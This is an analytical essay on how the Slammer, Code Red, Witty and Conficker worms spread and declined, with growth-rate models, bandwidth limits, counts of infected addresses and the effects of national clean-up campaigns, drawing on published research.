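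Slammer exploited a flaw that David Litchfield of Next Generation Security Software had discovered six months earlier, in July 2002. Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public. Slammer contained no code to damage its hosts, but its traffic disabled part of Bank of America's cash-machine network and the data-entry terminals of the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

### One packet and no waiting

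Code Red spread over TCP, the protocol that web servers use, which requires two machines to set up a connection before they exchange data. Its scanning threads therefore spent most of their time waiting for addresses that never replied. Such a worm is called latency-limited because its scan rate is limited by latency, the delay before a reply arrives. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* gives Code Red's scan rate as about 6 addresses a second. Running more threads helps only until the operating system reaches the number it can handle at once.

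Slammer used UDP, a protocol that sends single packets without first setting up a connection. The worm was 376 bytes long and fit, with its addressing information, into one 404-byte packet. Code Red was about ten times as large. Slammer's packet was both the probe and the infection, so a copy did not need to wait for a reply, and only its connection's bandwidth limited how fast it could send packets. Weaver and colleagues give a rate of 280 scans per second for each megabit per second of upload capacity.

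A machine with a 100-megabit connection could in principle make more than 30,000 scans a second. The fastest machine that Moore and colleagues observed made 26,000, and they estimate that hosts averaged about 4,000 early in the outbreak, which takes about 13 megabits per second. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) reports an average of 4,700 packets a second, measured directly from 46 infected machines at a national laboratory and a university. Both sites probably had faster connections than most.

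The formula K = sN / 2^32 accounts for much of the difference in speed between the two worms. If Code Red made 4.7 to 6 scans a second, Slammer scanned about 670 to 850 times as fast, but it is known to have infected only about a fifth as many hosts. Its compromise rate should then have been 140 to 180 times as high. The fitted rates, 7 per minute for Slammer and 1.6 per hour for Code Red, differ by a factor of about 260.

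Moore's group warned that this speed was not unique to UDP or to one flaw. They argued that a programmer could make any reasonably small worm bandwidth-limited, including one that spreads over TCP, although that would take more work.

### What the monitors could measure

Two programming mistakes in Slammer's random-number generator kept each copy from eventually reaching all 4.3 billion addresses. Each copy instead repeated a shorter cycle, which included some blocks of 65,536 addresses and left out others entirely. Many copies therefore never sent a packet to the networks the researchers were watching.

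The flaw hindered Slammer far less than the fixed seed had hindered the first version of Code Red. Each copy of Slammer took its seed from the number of milliseconds since its host had started up, so different hosts entered different loops. The chance of entering a loop was proportional to its length, so across many copies every address was about equally likely to receive a scan. The researchers could therefore scale up the traffic at a small monitor to estimate the worm's total scan rate, but they could not tell how many hosts were sending the scans.

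The researchers' best record came from the University of Wisconsin, which logged every packet sent to an otherwise unused network. That record has a gap starting about 2 minutes and 40 seconds after the worm began to spread, close to when scanning peaked. The other records were samples, too coarse to show changes over a few seconds. Still, every data set that covered a known share of the address space showed a peak of more than 55 million scans a second, which the worm reached in about three minutes.

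Moore and colleagues saw 74,856 distinct infected addresses in the first half hour and believe the true number was higher. According to Weaver and colleagues, the researchers could estimate the infected share only from the total scan rate and how much of the internet those scans would have covered, so the figure of 90% within ten minutes does not come from the count of addresses.

### Checking the published doubling times

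The doubling times Moore and colleagues published for Slammer and Code Red match 1/K, not ln 2 / K. For Slammer, this holds across their entire stated error range.

| Worm | Fitted K | 1/K | ln 2 / K | Published doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 7 per minute (6 to 8) | 8.6 seconds (7.5 to 10) | 5.9 seconds (5.2 to 6.9) | 8.5 seconds (±1) |
| Code Red, 19 July 2001 | 1.6 per hour | 37.5 minutes | 26 minutes | about 37 minutes |

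The most likely explanation is that the researchers fitted K, took its reciprocal and called the result a doubling time. Four of the six researchers, including Staniford, later called the 8.5 seconds a "time constant", the usual name for 1/K.

This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the error could instead be in the published K of 7 per minute. If the population did double every 8.5 seconds, K was only 4.9 per minute. The Code Red figures make that less likely, because taking 1/K is the only simple way to get 37 minutes from the rate that Moore and colleagues fitted.

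The two readings give different forecasts. In one minute, a population with K = 7 per minute grows about 1,100-fold, while one that doubles every 8.5 seconds grows about 130-fold.

### Predicting the growth rate from the scan rate

The scan rate and the size of the pool give an estimate of K without curve fitting. With 4,000 scans a second and 75,000 hosts, K is 4,000 × 75,000 / 2^32, or 0.07 per second. That is 4.2 per minute, a doubling time of about 10 seconds. The fitted rate of 7 per minute is 1.7 times as high.

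A larger pool would close the gap, because K is proportional to N. Each combination of growth rate and scan rate requires the following pool size.

| Growth rate | Pool at 4,000 scans a second | Pool at 4,700 scans a second |
|---|---|---|
| K = 7 per minute (doubling in 5.9 seconds) | 125,000 | 107,000 |
| K = 4.9 per minute (doubling in 8.5 seconds) | 88,000 | 75,000 |

The stated error of ±1 in the fitted rate widens the first estimate to between 107,000 and 143,000. The estimated pool falls to the 75,000 addresses that the monitors recorded only if 8.5 seconds is the true doubling time and the scan rate of two well-connected institutions applies to the whole internet. A pool of 100,000 or somewhat more fits the evidence better. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) puts the number of machines that Slammer infected between 75,000 and 100,000.

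The scan rate is the least reliable part of this estimate. Calculating an average per host requires a count of hosts, and nobody had a reliable count in the first minutes. If the average was 6,700 scans a second, the gap disappears without any change in the pool.

### Bandwidth ran out before hosts

If 75,000 hosts had each kept making 4,000 scans a second, as the logistic model assumes, the total rate would have levelled off at 300 million. The measured peak was 55 million, or about 730 per host if all 75,000 were active. The rate was lower because the hosts were competing for bandwidth, and more infected hosts would only have reduced each one's share. A shortage of uninfected machines cannot explain the shortfall, because it makes scans fail but does not make hosts send fewer.

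At the early rate of 4,000 scans a second each, fewer than 14,000 hosts, or about 18% of a pool of 75,000, could have produced the peak of 55 million scans a second. Some hosts had slowed down before the total peaked, so the infected share at that moment was probably higher, but nobody measured it.

Moore and colleagues compared the logistic model with probe counts from DShield, a project that collects firewall logs. The model fits extremely well until the probe rate abruptly levels off, whereas a logistic curve flattens gradually. Weaver and colleagues estimate that the worm grew undisturbed for about 40 seconds and report that some local networks were saturated in under a minute.

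Most of the congestion was at the edge of the internet, where a site's own link was usually much slower than the network inside the building. According to the slides from Weaver's group, the backbones, the long-distance links between providers, generally kept up. An office with a 10-megabit link could send out about 2,800 scans a second, and one infected server with a 100-megabit network card could generate ten times that many. A second infected server in the same office added nothing to the worm's total scan rate and did no further harm to the office's connection, which the first had already made useless.

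*A model of the spread of randomly scanning Internet worms* (2008) includes bandwidth limits in its equations. It treats the internet as a core with unlimited bandwidth, connected to each organisation's network by a single link, and tracks how the scan rate per infected host changes as these links fill. An earlier conference paper on the same model, *Coupled Kermack-McKendrick models for randomly scanning and bandwidth-saturating internet worms*, fitted it to the Slammer data and reproduced the total scan rate that reached the core.

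A rougher calculation shows how a bandwidth limit alters growth. If the total scan rate stays at 55 million a second once it reaches that level, each address receives a scan every 78 seconds on average, regardless of how many hosts are infected. The number of uninfected hosts then halves every 54 seconds, so new infections become rarer from the start of this phase. Going from 18% of the pool to 90% takes 2.7 minutes. If every infected host had kept up 4,000 scans a second, with a pool of 75,000, this would have taken less than one minute.

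Limited bandwidth thus slowed the last part of the outbreak but did not reduce the number of hosts the worm could infect. Each vulnerable host still received scans, and the worm eventually found nearly all of them.

By this calculation, infection reached 90% within five or six minutes of release, whereas Moore's group put it within ten. The longer time is probably more accurate for the worst-affected networks, because the calculation assumes that scans reach every network equally well, but some links were too full to carry them and some networks had shut down.

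### Why filtering came too late

Slammer was unusually easy to block because all its packets went to UDP port 1434, a numbered channel that few essential services used. A network could discard everything sent there with little disruption, and many sites did so within an hour. According to slides from Weaver's group, a substantial response came two or three hours after the worm's release, which was on a Friday night in the United States.

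By then almost every vulnerable machine carried the worm. Filters stopped its packets from clogging links, and scanning traffic fell over the following hours, but the machines behind the filters stayed infected. Moore and colleagues conclude that filtering did nothing to limit the spread.

Filters may have helped with the clean-up. Slammer ran only in memory, so restarting a machine removed it, but at the peak scan rate an unpatched machine that came back online would have received the worm again after 78 seconds on average. Blocking the port gave the machine's owner time to install the patch.

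Defenders would have had to act within about the first minute to prevent most of the infections. At K = 7 per minute, one infected host becomes about 1,100 after a minute, or around 1% of the pool. Weaver and colleagues also give defenders 30 seconds to a minute for any useful response, and conclude that only automatic defences could have worked.

The port Slammer used also helped defenders. Moore's group argue that if the worm had used the port for web pages or domain name lookups, blocking it might have done more damage than the worm. They also note that people noticed Slammer because it kept scanning. If it had stopped after ten minutes, identifying the attack might have taken hours or days, and many infected machines might never have been found.

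### Eight years in memory

Slammer survived for years, although restarting an infected machine erased it from that machine. Liston (2010), in *SQL Slammer Clean-up*, found it "still very much present on the Internet" after a month-long drive to remove it.

The formula for K may explain how such a fragile worm could last. Suppose only 1,000 vulnerable machines remained, each on a connection that allowed 280 scans a second. K would be 5.6 per day, so an infected machine would find another about every four hours. The worm would persist as long as machines ran for more than about four hours, on average, between restarts, and database servers usually run for far longer. Filters on port 1434 would raise that threshold, but it would take many of them to end the outbreak.

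Securelist's *The decline and fall of Slammer?* (2011) reports data from the security company Kaspersky Lab, whose software had been recording Slammer attacks on at least 200,000 machines a day. On 9 March 2011 the number fell sharply, then settled at around 15,000. The number of machines sending the attacks fell from 711 on 8 March to 296 on 12 March. These counts include only the senders that reached Kaspersky's customers, but they suggest that a few active copies can sustain a steady background of attacks. At 1 megabit per second each, 711 machines would try every IPv4 address about once every six hours.

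Nobody found the cause of the drop. Microsoft released patches that week, but none were for SQL Server. The earthquake in Japan came two days after the drop, and few of the attacked machines were there. A large provider might have started to filter the port, but attacks fell in China, Russia, Brazil, the United States and Spain, and Securelist knew of no provider that operated in all five countries. In *Port 1434*, Shortt (2011) also saw the drop in DShield's independent data, but admitted that the same numbers could be made to look like a slow and steady decline.

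### Witty, 2004: a pool of 12,000

Moore and colleagues pointed out that bandwidth-limited scanning lets a worm spread quickly even among machines running rare software, and that a worm like Slammer could infect a pool of 20,000 vulnerable machines in under an hour. Random scanning had seemed a poor way to attack such software because K falls in proportion to the size of the pool. Fourteen months after Slammer, the Witty worm spread about as fast through a smaller pool.

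Witty began to spread at 04:45 UTC on 20 March 2004 through a flaw in security products from Internet Security Systems, one day after the flaw became public. Like Slammer, it travelled in single UDP packets. Shannon and Moore estimate that it infected at most 12,000 machines. The number of active hosts levelled off after about 45 minutes.

Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, reconstructed the worm's random numbers and found that they never produced about 10% of all addresses and produced another 10% twice as often as the rest. This created an unplanned experiment on how scanning rate affects infection. Of the machines it would infect within 75 minutes, the worm had infected about a third of those scanned at the normal rate after 1,000 seconds, and half of those scanned twice as often. Theory predicts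 a similar gap. If two-thirds of machines escape infection at the normal rate, two-thirds squared, or 44%, should escape at twice that rate, leaving 56% infected.

Witty was also limited by bandwidth, though its exact traffic is uncertain. Shannon and Moore report a peak of more than 11 million packets a second. At that rate, a telescope with one in 256 of all addresses would have received about 43,000 packets a second, but Kumar and colleagues found that the telescope's link was full at about 11,000. They think it lost 30% of packets, which would put the worldwide total at about 4 million a second.

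The lower figure fits the observed timing. At a constant total of 4 million scans a second, the uninfected share of the pool halves every 12 minutes. If one-third of the pool is infected at 1,000 seconds, the worm reaches 90% about 50 minutes after its release, close to the 45 minutes it took for the number of active hosts to stabilise.

#### How many machines it started from

The San Diego telescope recorded 110 infected hosts in the first ten seconds. Shannon and Moore calculated that random scanning from a single host had practically no chance of finding so many so fast, and concluded that the attacker either had a list of vulnerable machines or had already broken into them. Kumar's group traced the early cluster to a single American military site and thought a list was more likely. At the growth rate of the following minutes, starting with 110 hosts instead of one would have saved about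 seven doublings, or roughly 20 minutes.

Errata Security (2014) offers a different explanation for the early jump. Some of the vulnerable products were sensors that inspected all traffic on a network link, and such a sensor could catch the worm from a packet addressed to any machine behind that link. A sensor monitoring 16 million addresses is 16 million times as likely to receive the worm as a machine with one address. On this account, the worm would have infected a small population of sensors within seconds, causing the jump, and a separate, much slower outbreak among ordinary machines would have followed.

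Kumar and colleagues had considered and rejected this possibility. They found that many of the early machines began scanning before any worm packet had reached even the surrounding block of 65,536 addresses. Errata Security replies that the Army ran its sensors from one address range but placed them on networks across the country. If so, the block around a sensor's own address does not indicate what traffic the sensor was watching.

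The stronger evidence for the sensor theory is the padding in the packets. Witty padded its packets with leftover data from its host's memory, and each new copy passed on part of the padding it had received. A hundred starting machines should have left about a hundred different patterns. Errata Security found two, and traced four generations of infection within the first third of a second. This favours a start from one machine that quickly hit two sensors. If so, the attacker had no list, and the apparent head start came from hosts that were exceptionally easy to hit.

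#### A worm that destroyed its hosts

After every 20,000 packets it sent, Witty tried to overwrite a random part of its host's disk. A host sending at the average rate of 357 packets a second reached that count in under a minute. The damage eventually crashed the machine, often permanently, which removed it from both the infected population and the pool of vulnerable machines.

Half of the infected hosts were inactive after twelve hours. Shannon and Moore attribute this rapid decline mainly to the disk damage, and partly to filtering and repairs. But the damage came far too slowly to hinder the spread. A half-life of twelve hours corresponds to a removal rate of about 0.06 per hour, while the growth up to the 1,000-second mark implies a compromise rate of about 13 per hour, more than 200 times as high.

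### A simulated upper limit on speed

Nearly all the scans from both worms missed. With 75,000 vulnerable machines on the internet, a random scan hits one about once in 57,000 attempts, and with 12,000, about once in 358,000. Staniford and colleagues asked how fast a worm could spread without searching, if its author already had a complete list of vulnerable addresses. They called this a flash worm. No one had reported one on the real internet when they wrote, and their results come from a simulation.

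The simulation assumed:

- a pool of one million hosts, all on the list
- a starting machine that can send 750 megabits per second
- relaying hosts as fast as the top 5% of those that Witty infected, which means at least 1 megabit per second
- delays drawn from real measurements of the internet, with an average of 103 milliseconds for a packet to reach its destination.

Over 100 simulated runs, the worm took an average of 510 milliseconds to reach 95% of the hosts and 1.2 seconds to reach 99%. A version that had to set up TCP connections took 1.3 and 3.3 seconds. Two years earlier, members of the same group had estimated just under 30 seconds for this many hosts.

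Bandwidth is no longer the main constraint at this speed. The worm needs only about 10 gigabits per second in total, compared with 165 for Slammer at its peak, because it sends so few useless packets. The infection passes through one layer of relaying hosts, so most copies cross the internet twice, and the two crossings alone take about 0.2 seconds on average. The last 1% takes much longer because a few regions are badly connected.

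The half second is not a strict minimum. In *Top speed of flash worms revisited*, Nicol (2006) kept the same bandwidth and delay assumptions but timed the deliveries to suit the connections, and found that the million-host worm spread nearly twice as fast. Nicol also stressed that the original result depends on finding and using high-bandwidth hosts.

The list is the more demanding assumption. The simulated time excludes the search for a million vulnerable machines, during which owners patch or replace machines. Any machine missing from the list escapes infection, but outdated entries do limited harm in this design. Staniford and colleagues calculate that the share of listed addresses that escape infection is at most twice the share that were not vulnerable in the first place.

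A worm can also get addresses from its hosts as it spreads. Staniford's group cite rough calculations by Hindocha and Chien for a worm that follows the contact lists of instant-messaging users. It would take 6 to 157 seconds to reach 500,000 machines, depending on the assumptions about those lists and the delay at each step.

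## Conficker, 2008 onwards: millions of infections and a slow decline

Conficker began to spread among Windows computers on 21 November 2008. Code Red and Slammer each did most of their spreading within a day, but Conficker kept growing in most countries until about the end of 2010, and nearly a million machines still carried it in 2014. Each copy regularly checked for new instructions, which made the infected machines a botnet, a group of computers that one operator can command. Defenders took most of this botnet away from its operator within months, but the infections remained.

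### The first day

On 23 October, 29 days earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that Conficker used. Other malicious programs were already exploiting the flaw. *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems* (Lemos, 2016) reports that these first attacks infected fewer than a dozen systems a day.

The San Diego telescope recorded the outbreak from its first hours. *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* (Aben 2009) reports that about 1,000 to 2,000 addresses normally probed port 445, which the flawed Windows service used, each hour. On 21 November the hourly count rose in an S-shaped curve to 114,911 between 17:00 and 18:00 UTC. Aben's best candidate for the first probe from an infected host came at 01:44. If the worm started from one machine at that time, it doubled every 56 minutes on average, and faster before the curve began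 to flatten. The same calculation gives 45 minutes for Code Red's whole outbreak.

The worm's growth flattened, as it would at saturation, when it had reached only a small part of the population it would eventually infect. The busiest hour before the next variant appeared was on 1 December, with 145,586 addresses, just 27% more than the first day's maximum. Random scanning had apparently found most of the machines it could reach, while millions of others were still behind firewalls or otherwise out of reach.

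A programming error also limited the random scans. Two of the 32 bits in each address never changed, so these scans covered only a quarter of IPv4 addresses. An infected machine could still spread the worm to nearby machines in the other three-quarters.

### Random and local scanning

Infected machines scanned in three ways. They tried random addresses, addresses on their own local network, and addresses in the ten preceding blocks of 256. Zhang, Zhou and Chain (2014), in *Hybrid Epidemics*, built a model of all three. In one time step, an uninfected machine escapes the worm with probability

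P = (1 − b₁)^I × (1 − b₂)^J × (1 − b₃)^L

where I is the number of infected machines on the whole internet, J the average number in one block of 256 addresses, and L the average number in ten neighbouring blocks. The constants b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the chances that a single infected machine infects a given vulnerable one by random, local and neighbourhood scanning. If S machines are uninfected, S(1 − P) of them catch the worm in that step.

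A local scan chooses among 256 addresses and a random scan among 2^30, so a local scan is about four million times as likely to hit a particular machine in its range. But it can hit only the few vulnerable machines in that block, so the worm needs random scans to reach new blocks.

Zhang and colleagues counted 430,135 infected addresses in the telescope's data for the first day. They attributed about 61% of new infections to local scanning, 23% to neighbourhood scanning and 16% to random scanning. From this they concluded that random or local scanning alone would not have caused a significant outbreak.

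Their method probably underestimates the share of infections that came from random scanning. They counted an infection as local whenever the same block already contained an infected machine, even though a random scan could have found the new machine. An infected machine that received a new address in the same block would also appear as a new local infection.

Aben used the programming error as a separate test. Random scans could infect only machines in the reachable quarter of the address space, and about 25% of the addresses probing port 445 before the outbreak were in that quarter. Between 01:30 and 05:00 on the first day, over 70% of new addresses were. If a quarter of the machines infected by other routes were in the reachable part, random scanning accounted for about 60% of new addresses in those hours. The true figure may be lower, because neighbouring machines have similar addresses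 and a local scan from a reachable machine often finds another reachable one.

The share then declined through the day but stayed well above 25%. Both sets of results make sense if random scanning caused most of the early infections and local scanning then spread the worm through the surrounding networks.

### Five variants in five months

The author released new versions in quick succession, and each changed how the worm spread or how it received updates. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes them:

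| Variant | First seen | Routes to new machines | How infected machines found updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | The Windows flaw | 250 new domain names a day |
| B | 29 December 2008 | The Windows flaw, USB drives, shared folders with weak passwords | 250 new domain names a day |
| B++ | February 2009 | Same as B | Adds a way to update without a domain name |
| C | Early March 2009 | None | 500 names a day out of 50,000, and other infected machines |
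| E | 7 April 2009 | The Windows flaw | Other infected machines |

Variant B could infect machines that scans from the internet could not reach. An employee could carry it past a company's firewall on a USB drive, and it could then spread through the internal network. It could also infect a patched machine that had a weak password on a shared folder. The telescope recorded more scanning from 29 December, but it would have missed most of the growth behind firewalls.

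Variant C replaced A and B on machines already infected. It did not look for new ones, and CAIDA saw probes to port 445 fall sharply after C's release. Infected machines instead contacted one another over a peer-to-peer network, which they could use to pass on updates. The peer-to-peer traffic peaked on 17 March 2009 and had halved by 25 April.

Variant E resumed scanning for new machines and installed other software for making money, including a fake anti-virus program. It removed itself on 3 May and left C in place. Variants A and B remained far more common than C and kept spreading.

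### Why one logistic curve does not fit

The logistic model needs a fixed pool of vulnerable machines and a constant compromise rate. For Conficker, both changed repeatedly.

Patching slowly shrank the pool of computers the worm could infect. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers were still unpatched in January 2009. Variant B enlarged the pool again by adding ways to spread that did not rely on the flaw. It also dropped a check that had stopped variant A from infecting computers with a Ukrainian keyboard.

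The compromise rate changed too. Variant A needed a file that matched addresses to countries, which it got from an outside website, and its spread may have slowed when security researchers cut off access to that file. Variant B carried its own copy. The worm also spread on USB drives that people moved between offices, at a very different pace from a program trying several addresses a second.

Rendon's report describes people who saved their files to a USB drive, cleaned the computer and then reinfected it by plugging the drive back in. The record contains at least two S-shaped curves, one lasting about sixteen hours on the first day and another about two years.

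### How many machines carried the worm

Published counts of Conficker infections range from 200,000 to over 200 million, depending mainly on the method and the length of time they cover. On 21 November, for example, the telescope recorded 114,911 infected addresses in its busiest hour and 430,135 over the whole day.

On 25 January 2009, a sinkhole logged 1.51 million addresses and the telescope recorded 1.27 million. Only 580,722 appeared in both, so the telescope recorded 38% of the addresses the sinkhole logged. If it recorded the same share of all infected addresses, there were about 3.3 million of them, more than twice what either method found. This estimate is rough because some addresses on either list may have had nothing to do with Conficker, which would inflate it, while machines that neither method could detect would make it too low.

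#### Counting variant C through peer-to-peer traffic

The sinkholes were badly suited to variant C because it communicated mainly with other infected machines. CAIDA identified variant C's traffic by a formula that links a packet's destination address to its port number, and counted nearly three million addresses on 17 March. This total is probably too high, because even before that day's surge the method was detecting up to 400,000 hosts an hour, most of which CAIDA regarded as false matches.

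A few weeks later, the security company Kaspersky Lab found only 200,652 addresses in the peer-to-peer network in 24 hours, as eWeek's *Conficker infection analysis turns spotlight on number of compromises* reports. A Kaspersky researcher stressed that these were just the participants the company had detected and that the total number of infected machines was still in the millions.

Rhiannon Weaver (2010), in *A Probabilistic Population Study of the Conficker-C Botnet*, tried to estimate the number of infected machines instead of addresses. All copies of variant C ran the same code, so she could calculate how many times an hour one infected machine should contact a monitored part of the internet. From the total traffic, she could then estimate how many machines were active, even if several shared an address. The method works only for variant C, which made up a small part of the Conficker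 population.

#### One day, eight days and six weeks

Counts of variants A and B came mostly from sinkholes run by members of the Conficker Working Group, a coalition of security companies, researchers and domain registries. The group's count was 4.6 million in spring 2009 (Computerwoche, *Conficker group says worm 4.6 million strong*) and had reached 5.5 million addresses by 24 July (Internet News, *Researchers*). In December, DiMino (2009) put the botnet at 6.5 million in *Conficker may be forgotten, but it's not gone*.

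In *Conficker and Beyond*, Shin and Gu counted 24.9 million addresses in sinkhole data from the first eight days of January 2010. They used this as an estimate of the number of victims but acknowledged that it might not be exact. Their data suggest that reassigned addresses inflated the count substantially. About 1.7 million of the addresses belonged to a single Chinese domain, and more than 99% of those had the word "dynamic" in their names, which indicates that the provider changes them regularly. In one Vietnamese network, more than 60% of all 65,536 addresses appeared in the data.

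As with Code Red, counting IP addresses overstates the number of infected machines, and the overcount grows with the length of the period. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) report 12 million addresses over six weeks at the end of 2014, when they estimated that nearly a million machines were infected. That is about 12 addresses per machine, or a new one every three and a half days. Their log for all of 2009 contains 223 million addresses.

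| Date | Method | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2009 | Telescope | One day | 1.27 million addresses |
| 25 January 2009 | Sinkhole | One day | 1.51 million addresses |
| 17 March 2009 | Telescope, variant C only | One day | Nearly 3 million addresses |
| April 2009 | Peer-to-peer traffic, variant C or E | One day | 200,652 addresses |
| January 2010 | Sinkhole | Eight days | 24.9 million addresses |
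| End of 2014 | Sinkhole | Six weeks | 12 million addresses |
| 2014 | Sinkhole, adjusted for reassigned addresses | Not a running total | Nearly 1 million machines |

Nobody could reliably convert a daily count of IP addresses into a number of infected computers. Rendon's report estimates that about 6 million addresses in late 2009 represented between 5 and 13 million computers, since many computers can share an address. Two years after the outbreak, SecurityWeek took 4 million addresses a day to mean about 2 million computers. The first estimate is mostly above the address count and the second is half of it, so the often-quoted totals of more than 10 million are no better established than much lower ones.

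### Blocking the operator

The Working Group set out to register or block every domain name that Conficker generated before the author could use it. For variants A and B this meant 250 names a day.

Variant C raised the number of domain names to 50,000 a day from 1 April 2009, spread over more than 100 top-level domains (endings such as .com or a country code). The group had less than three weeks to organise the registries, and succeeded with help from ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system.

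The group's blocking cut the author off from most infected machines, but not all. Asghari and colleagues report that the group made small errors on two occasions in March, which let the author update part of the population to variant C. According to The Rendon Group, nearly a million machines received the update. These machines could then pass on new code directly, and they did so in April with variant E.

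An earlier attempt to control another botnet, Srizbi, shows how much work this requires. In late 2008 the security company FireEye registered Srizbi's domain names before its operators could. FireEye could not afford to continue for more than about two weeks, and the operators regained control. The Conficker group spread the work over many organisations and kept blocking names for years.

The damage the group prevented is harder to estimate. The author never used most of the botnet for a large attack, and Rendon's interviewees suggested several reasons, including that the attention had scared the author off. One suspected that Conficker was a distraction from other malware.

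Members of the group said their greatest success was keeping the author from controlling the botnet, and their greatest failure was not getting infected machines cleaned. The two tasks were largely separate technically. Blocking the domain names did not slow variants A and B, which spread without instructions. The worm also used encryption to stop anyone else from giving it commands, so a sinkhole could record an infected machine but could not tell the worm to delete itself.

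The infected machines remained a risk even without an operator. Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker's addresses with those of the GameoverZeus botnet, a more serious threat at the time. Over six weeks, 15% of the GameoverZeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker log. Reassigned and shared addresses may inflate this figure, but the overlap was still 6% when they compared the addresses by day.

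### Measuring the decline

Asghari and colleagues used sinkhole data from February 2009 to September 2014. They studied 62 countries, leaving out India, where many customers of one provider can share an IP address, and Malaysia, whose counts fluctuated for months at a time.

The researchers counted the addresses seen each hour and averaged the hourly counts. An hourly count misses machines that are switched off or do not contact the sinkhole in that hour, but few machines change address within an hour, which makes countries easier to compare. Dutch customers could keep an address for months, while German customers typically got a new one every day, so a weekly count would have made Germany look far worse. The researchers then divided each count by the country's number of broadband subscribers. They also removed the 10% of weekly values furthest from the surrounding trend, because sinkhole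 failures had caused sudden drops.

For each country they fitted a curve in two parts:

before the peak: B(t) = M / (1 + e^(−r(t − T)))

after the peak: B(t) = H e^(−g(t − P))

Here B is the number of infected machines per subscriber, M the ceiling that the growth approaches, r the growth rate and T the midpoint of the growth phase. P is the time of the peak, H its height and g the decay rate. The curve describes the data without any assumption about how machines caught the worm or how people removed it. The researchers had also tried the Kermack–McKendrick model, but it does not allow for reinfection, and for some countries several combinations of parameters fitted the data equally well.

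The two-part curve fitted closely, with R² between 0.95 and 1 in every country. Peaks clustered around the last weeks of 2010, and no patch or arrest at that time could explain the turning point. The researchers think the worm had run out of vulnerable machines.

A constant decay rate means that the population loses the same share each year. The rates below come from the paper, and the half-lives follow from ln 2 / g:

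| Countries | Decay rate per week | Decline per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the range | About 0.005 | 23% | 2.7 years |
| Median | 0.009 | 37% | 1.5 years |
| Fast end of the range | Above 0.013 | More than 50% | Less than 1 year |

Conficker declined fastest in Belarus. Even there, the number of infected machines fell far more slowly than the number vulnerable to Code Red had in late July 2001, when owners were patching about 1.5% of them a day.

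#### Clean-up and reinfection

The rate g, which Asghari and colleagues call a clean-up rate, is the difference between removals and new infections. The infected population can therefore decline slowly even when owners are cleaning many machines. If owners clean 3% of infected machines in a week and new infections equal 2% of the infected population, that population falls by 1%.

Variant C had no way to infect new machines, so its decline gives an idea of how large this effect was. In Rendon's report, it fell from over a million addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December. Its half-life was therefore five to six months, and its decay rate was roughly three to four times the median for Conficker as a whole. The Working Group's count of variants A and B rose over much the same period.

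This comparison is imperfect because owners may have cleaned the machines infected with variant C unusually fast. C received worldwide press coverage around 1 April, and the fake anti-virus program that came with E may have alerted them. However, C had stronger defences against removal. Reinfection probably explains part of Conficker's persistence, but these counts are too rough to show how much.

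### National clean-up campaigns

Several countries set up programmes in which internet providers warned customers whose machines were infected and helped to clean the machines. Asghari and colleagues list Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Finland, which had run a similar system since 2005.

Infections did not grow visibly slower or decline visibly faster in these countries than in the others. Some had low peaks, but so did similar wealthy countries without a programme. A statistical test comparing decay rates gave a p-value of 0.54, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time.

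The test cannot rule out a modest effect, because it compares only a handful of countries with more than 50 others, and the programmes started at different times and did different things. Staff at the German centre told the researchers that much of the country's response to Conficker had taken place before the centre opened in 2010.

The researchers doubted that the programmes had missed Conficker because they worked through internet providers. In 2010, between 64% and 89% of infected machines in these seven countries were on providers' consumer networks, and participants in Germany and the Netherlands said that providers had received the Conficker data. The providers may not have acted on it, since the botnet no longer seemed dangerous.

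The Netherlands is an exception. The share of its infected machines on consumer networks fell from 72% in 2010 to 37% in 2013. The ratio of infected machines on consumer networks to those elsewhere in the country therefore fell from 2.6 to 0.6, compared with a fall from 4.3 to 3 in countries without a programme. The two largest Dutch providers had been running their own clean-up programmes, which may explain the larger fall. A national decay rate would not show such an effect if other Dutch networks were slow to clean their machines.

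Two North American providers that notified infected customers reported that some ignored repeated warnings and others were soon reinfected. The providers could not always distribute a removal tool, so customers sometimes had to find one on another website. Both had low peak infection rates, which Asghari's group took as a sign that the providers' work had helped, although providers that contact their customers may also differ in other ways.

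Finland's infection rates were consistently low, which the researchers credit to its long-running system. But Asghari told the magazine CIO, in *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*, that Norway and Sweden had kept Conficker under control without such a system, so Finland might have done just as well without its own.

### What went with high peaks and fast declines

Peak infection rates ranged from 0.01% of broadband subscribers in some countries to over 1% in others, with a median of 0.1%. These figures use the hourly count, so the actual share of subscribers infected was higher.

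Part of the variation came from the number of machines that could catch the worm. Countries where more people used Windows XP or Vista had higher peaks, with a correlation of 0.55. Asghari and colleagues adjusted for this and then looked at two further features:

- Countries with a low score on an index of digital development had 2.2 times as many infections per XP or Vista user as those with a high score.
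- Countries with a high rate of unlicensed software had 5.5 times as many as those with a low rate.

"High" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below the average, and each figure is calculated with the other feature held constant. Together the two features account for 78% of the variation in the adjusted peak.

Unlicensed copies of Windows plausibly kept more machines vulnerable to Conficker. People who used them often turned off automatic updates for fear that an update would disable the system. Microsoft offered them security patches, but some copies could not install the relevant one until the user added an older update by hand.

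The correlation alone cannot establish this. Unlicensed software and low digital development tend to occur together, and both are more common in poorer countries. Those countries may also have more computers behind each broadband subscription, which would raise infections per subscriber even if each computer were no more likely to be infected than computers elsewhere. Comparing licensed and unlicensed machines within one country would be a better test.

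Conficker grew slightly more slowly in countries with faster broadband (a correlation of −0.30), the opposite of what one might expect from Slammer. The researchers attribute this to other differences between the countries, such as wealth.

None of these features explains the speed of the decline. Belarus had the fastest decay and a peak well above the median, and countries with high peaks were not generally slower to clean up. The paper concludes that national conditions influenced both the spread and the clean-up of Conficker, but the 78% figure applies only to the peak. If unlicensed software mattered, it probably made more machines vulnerable but had much less effect on how quickly owners removed the worm.

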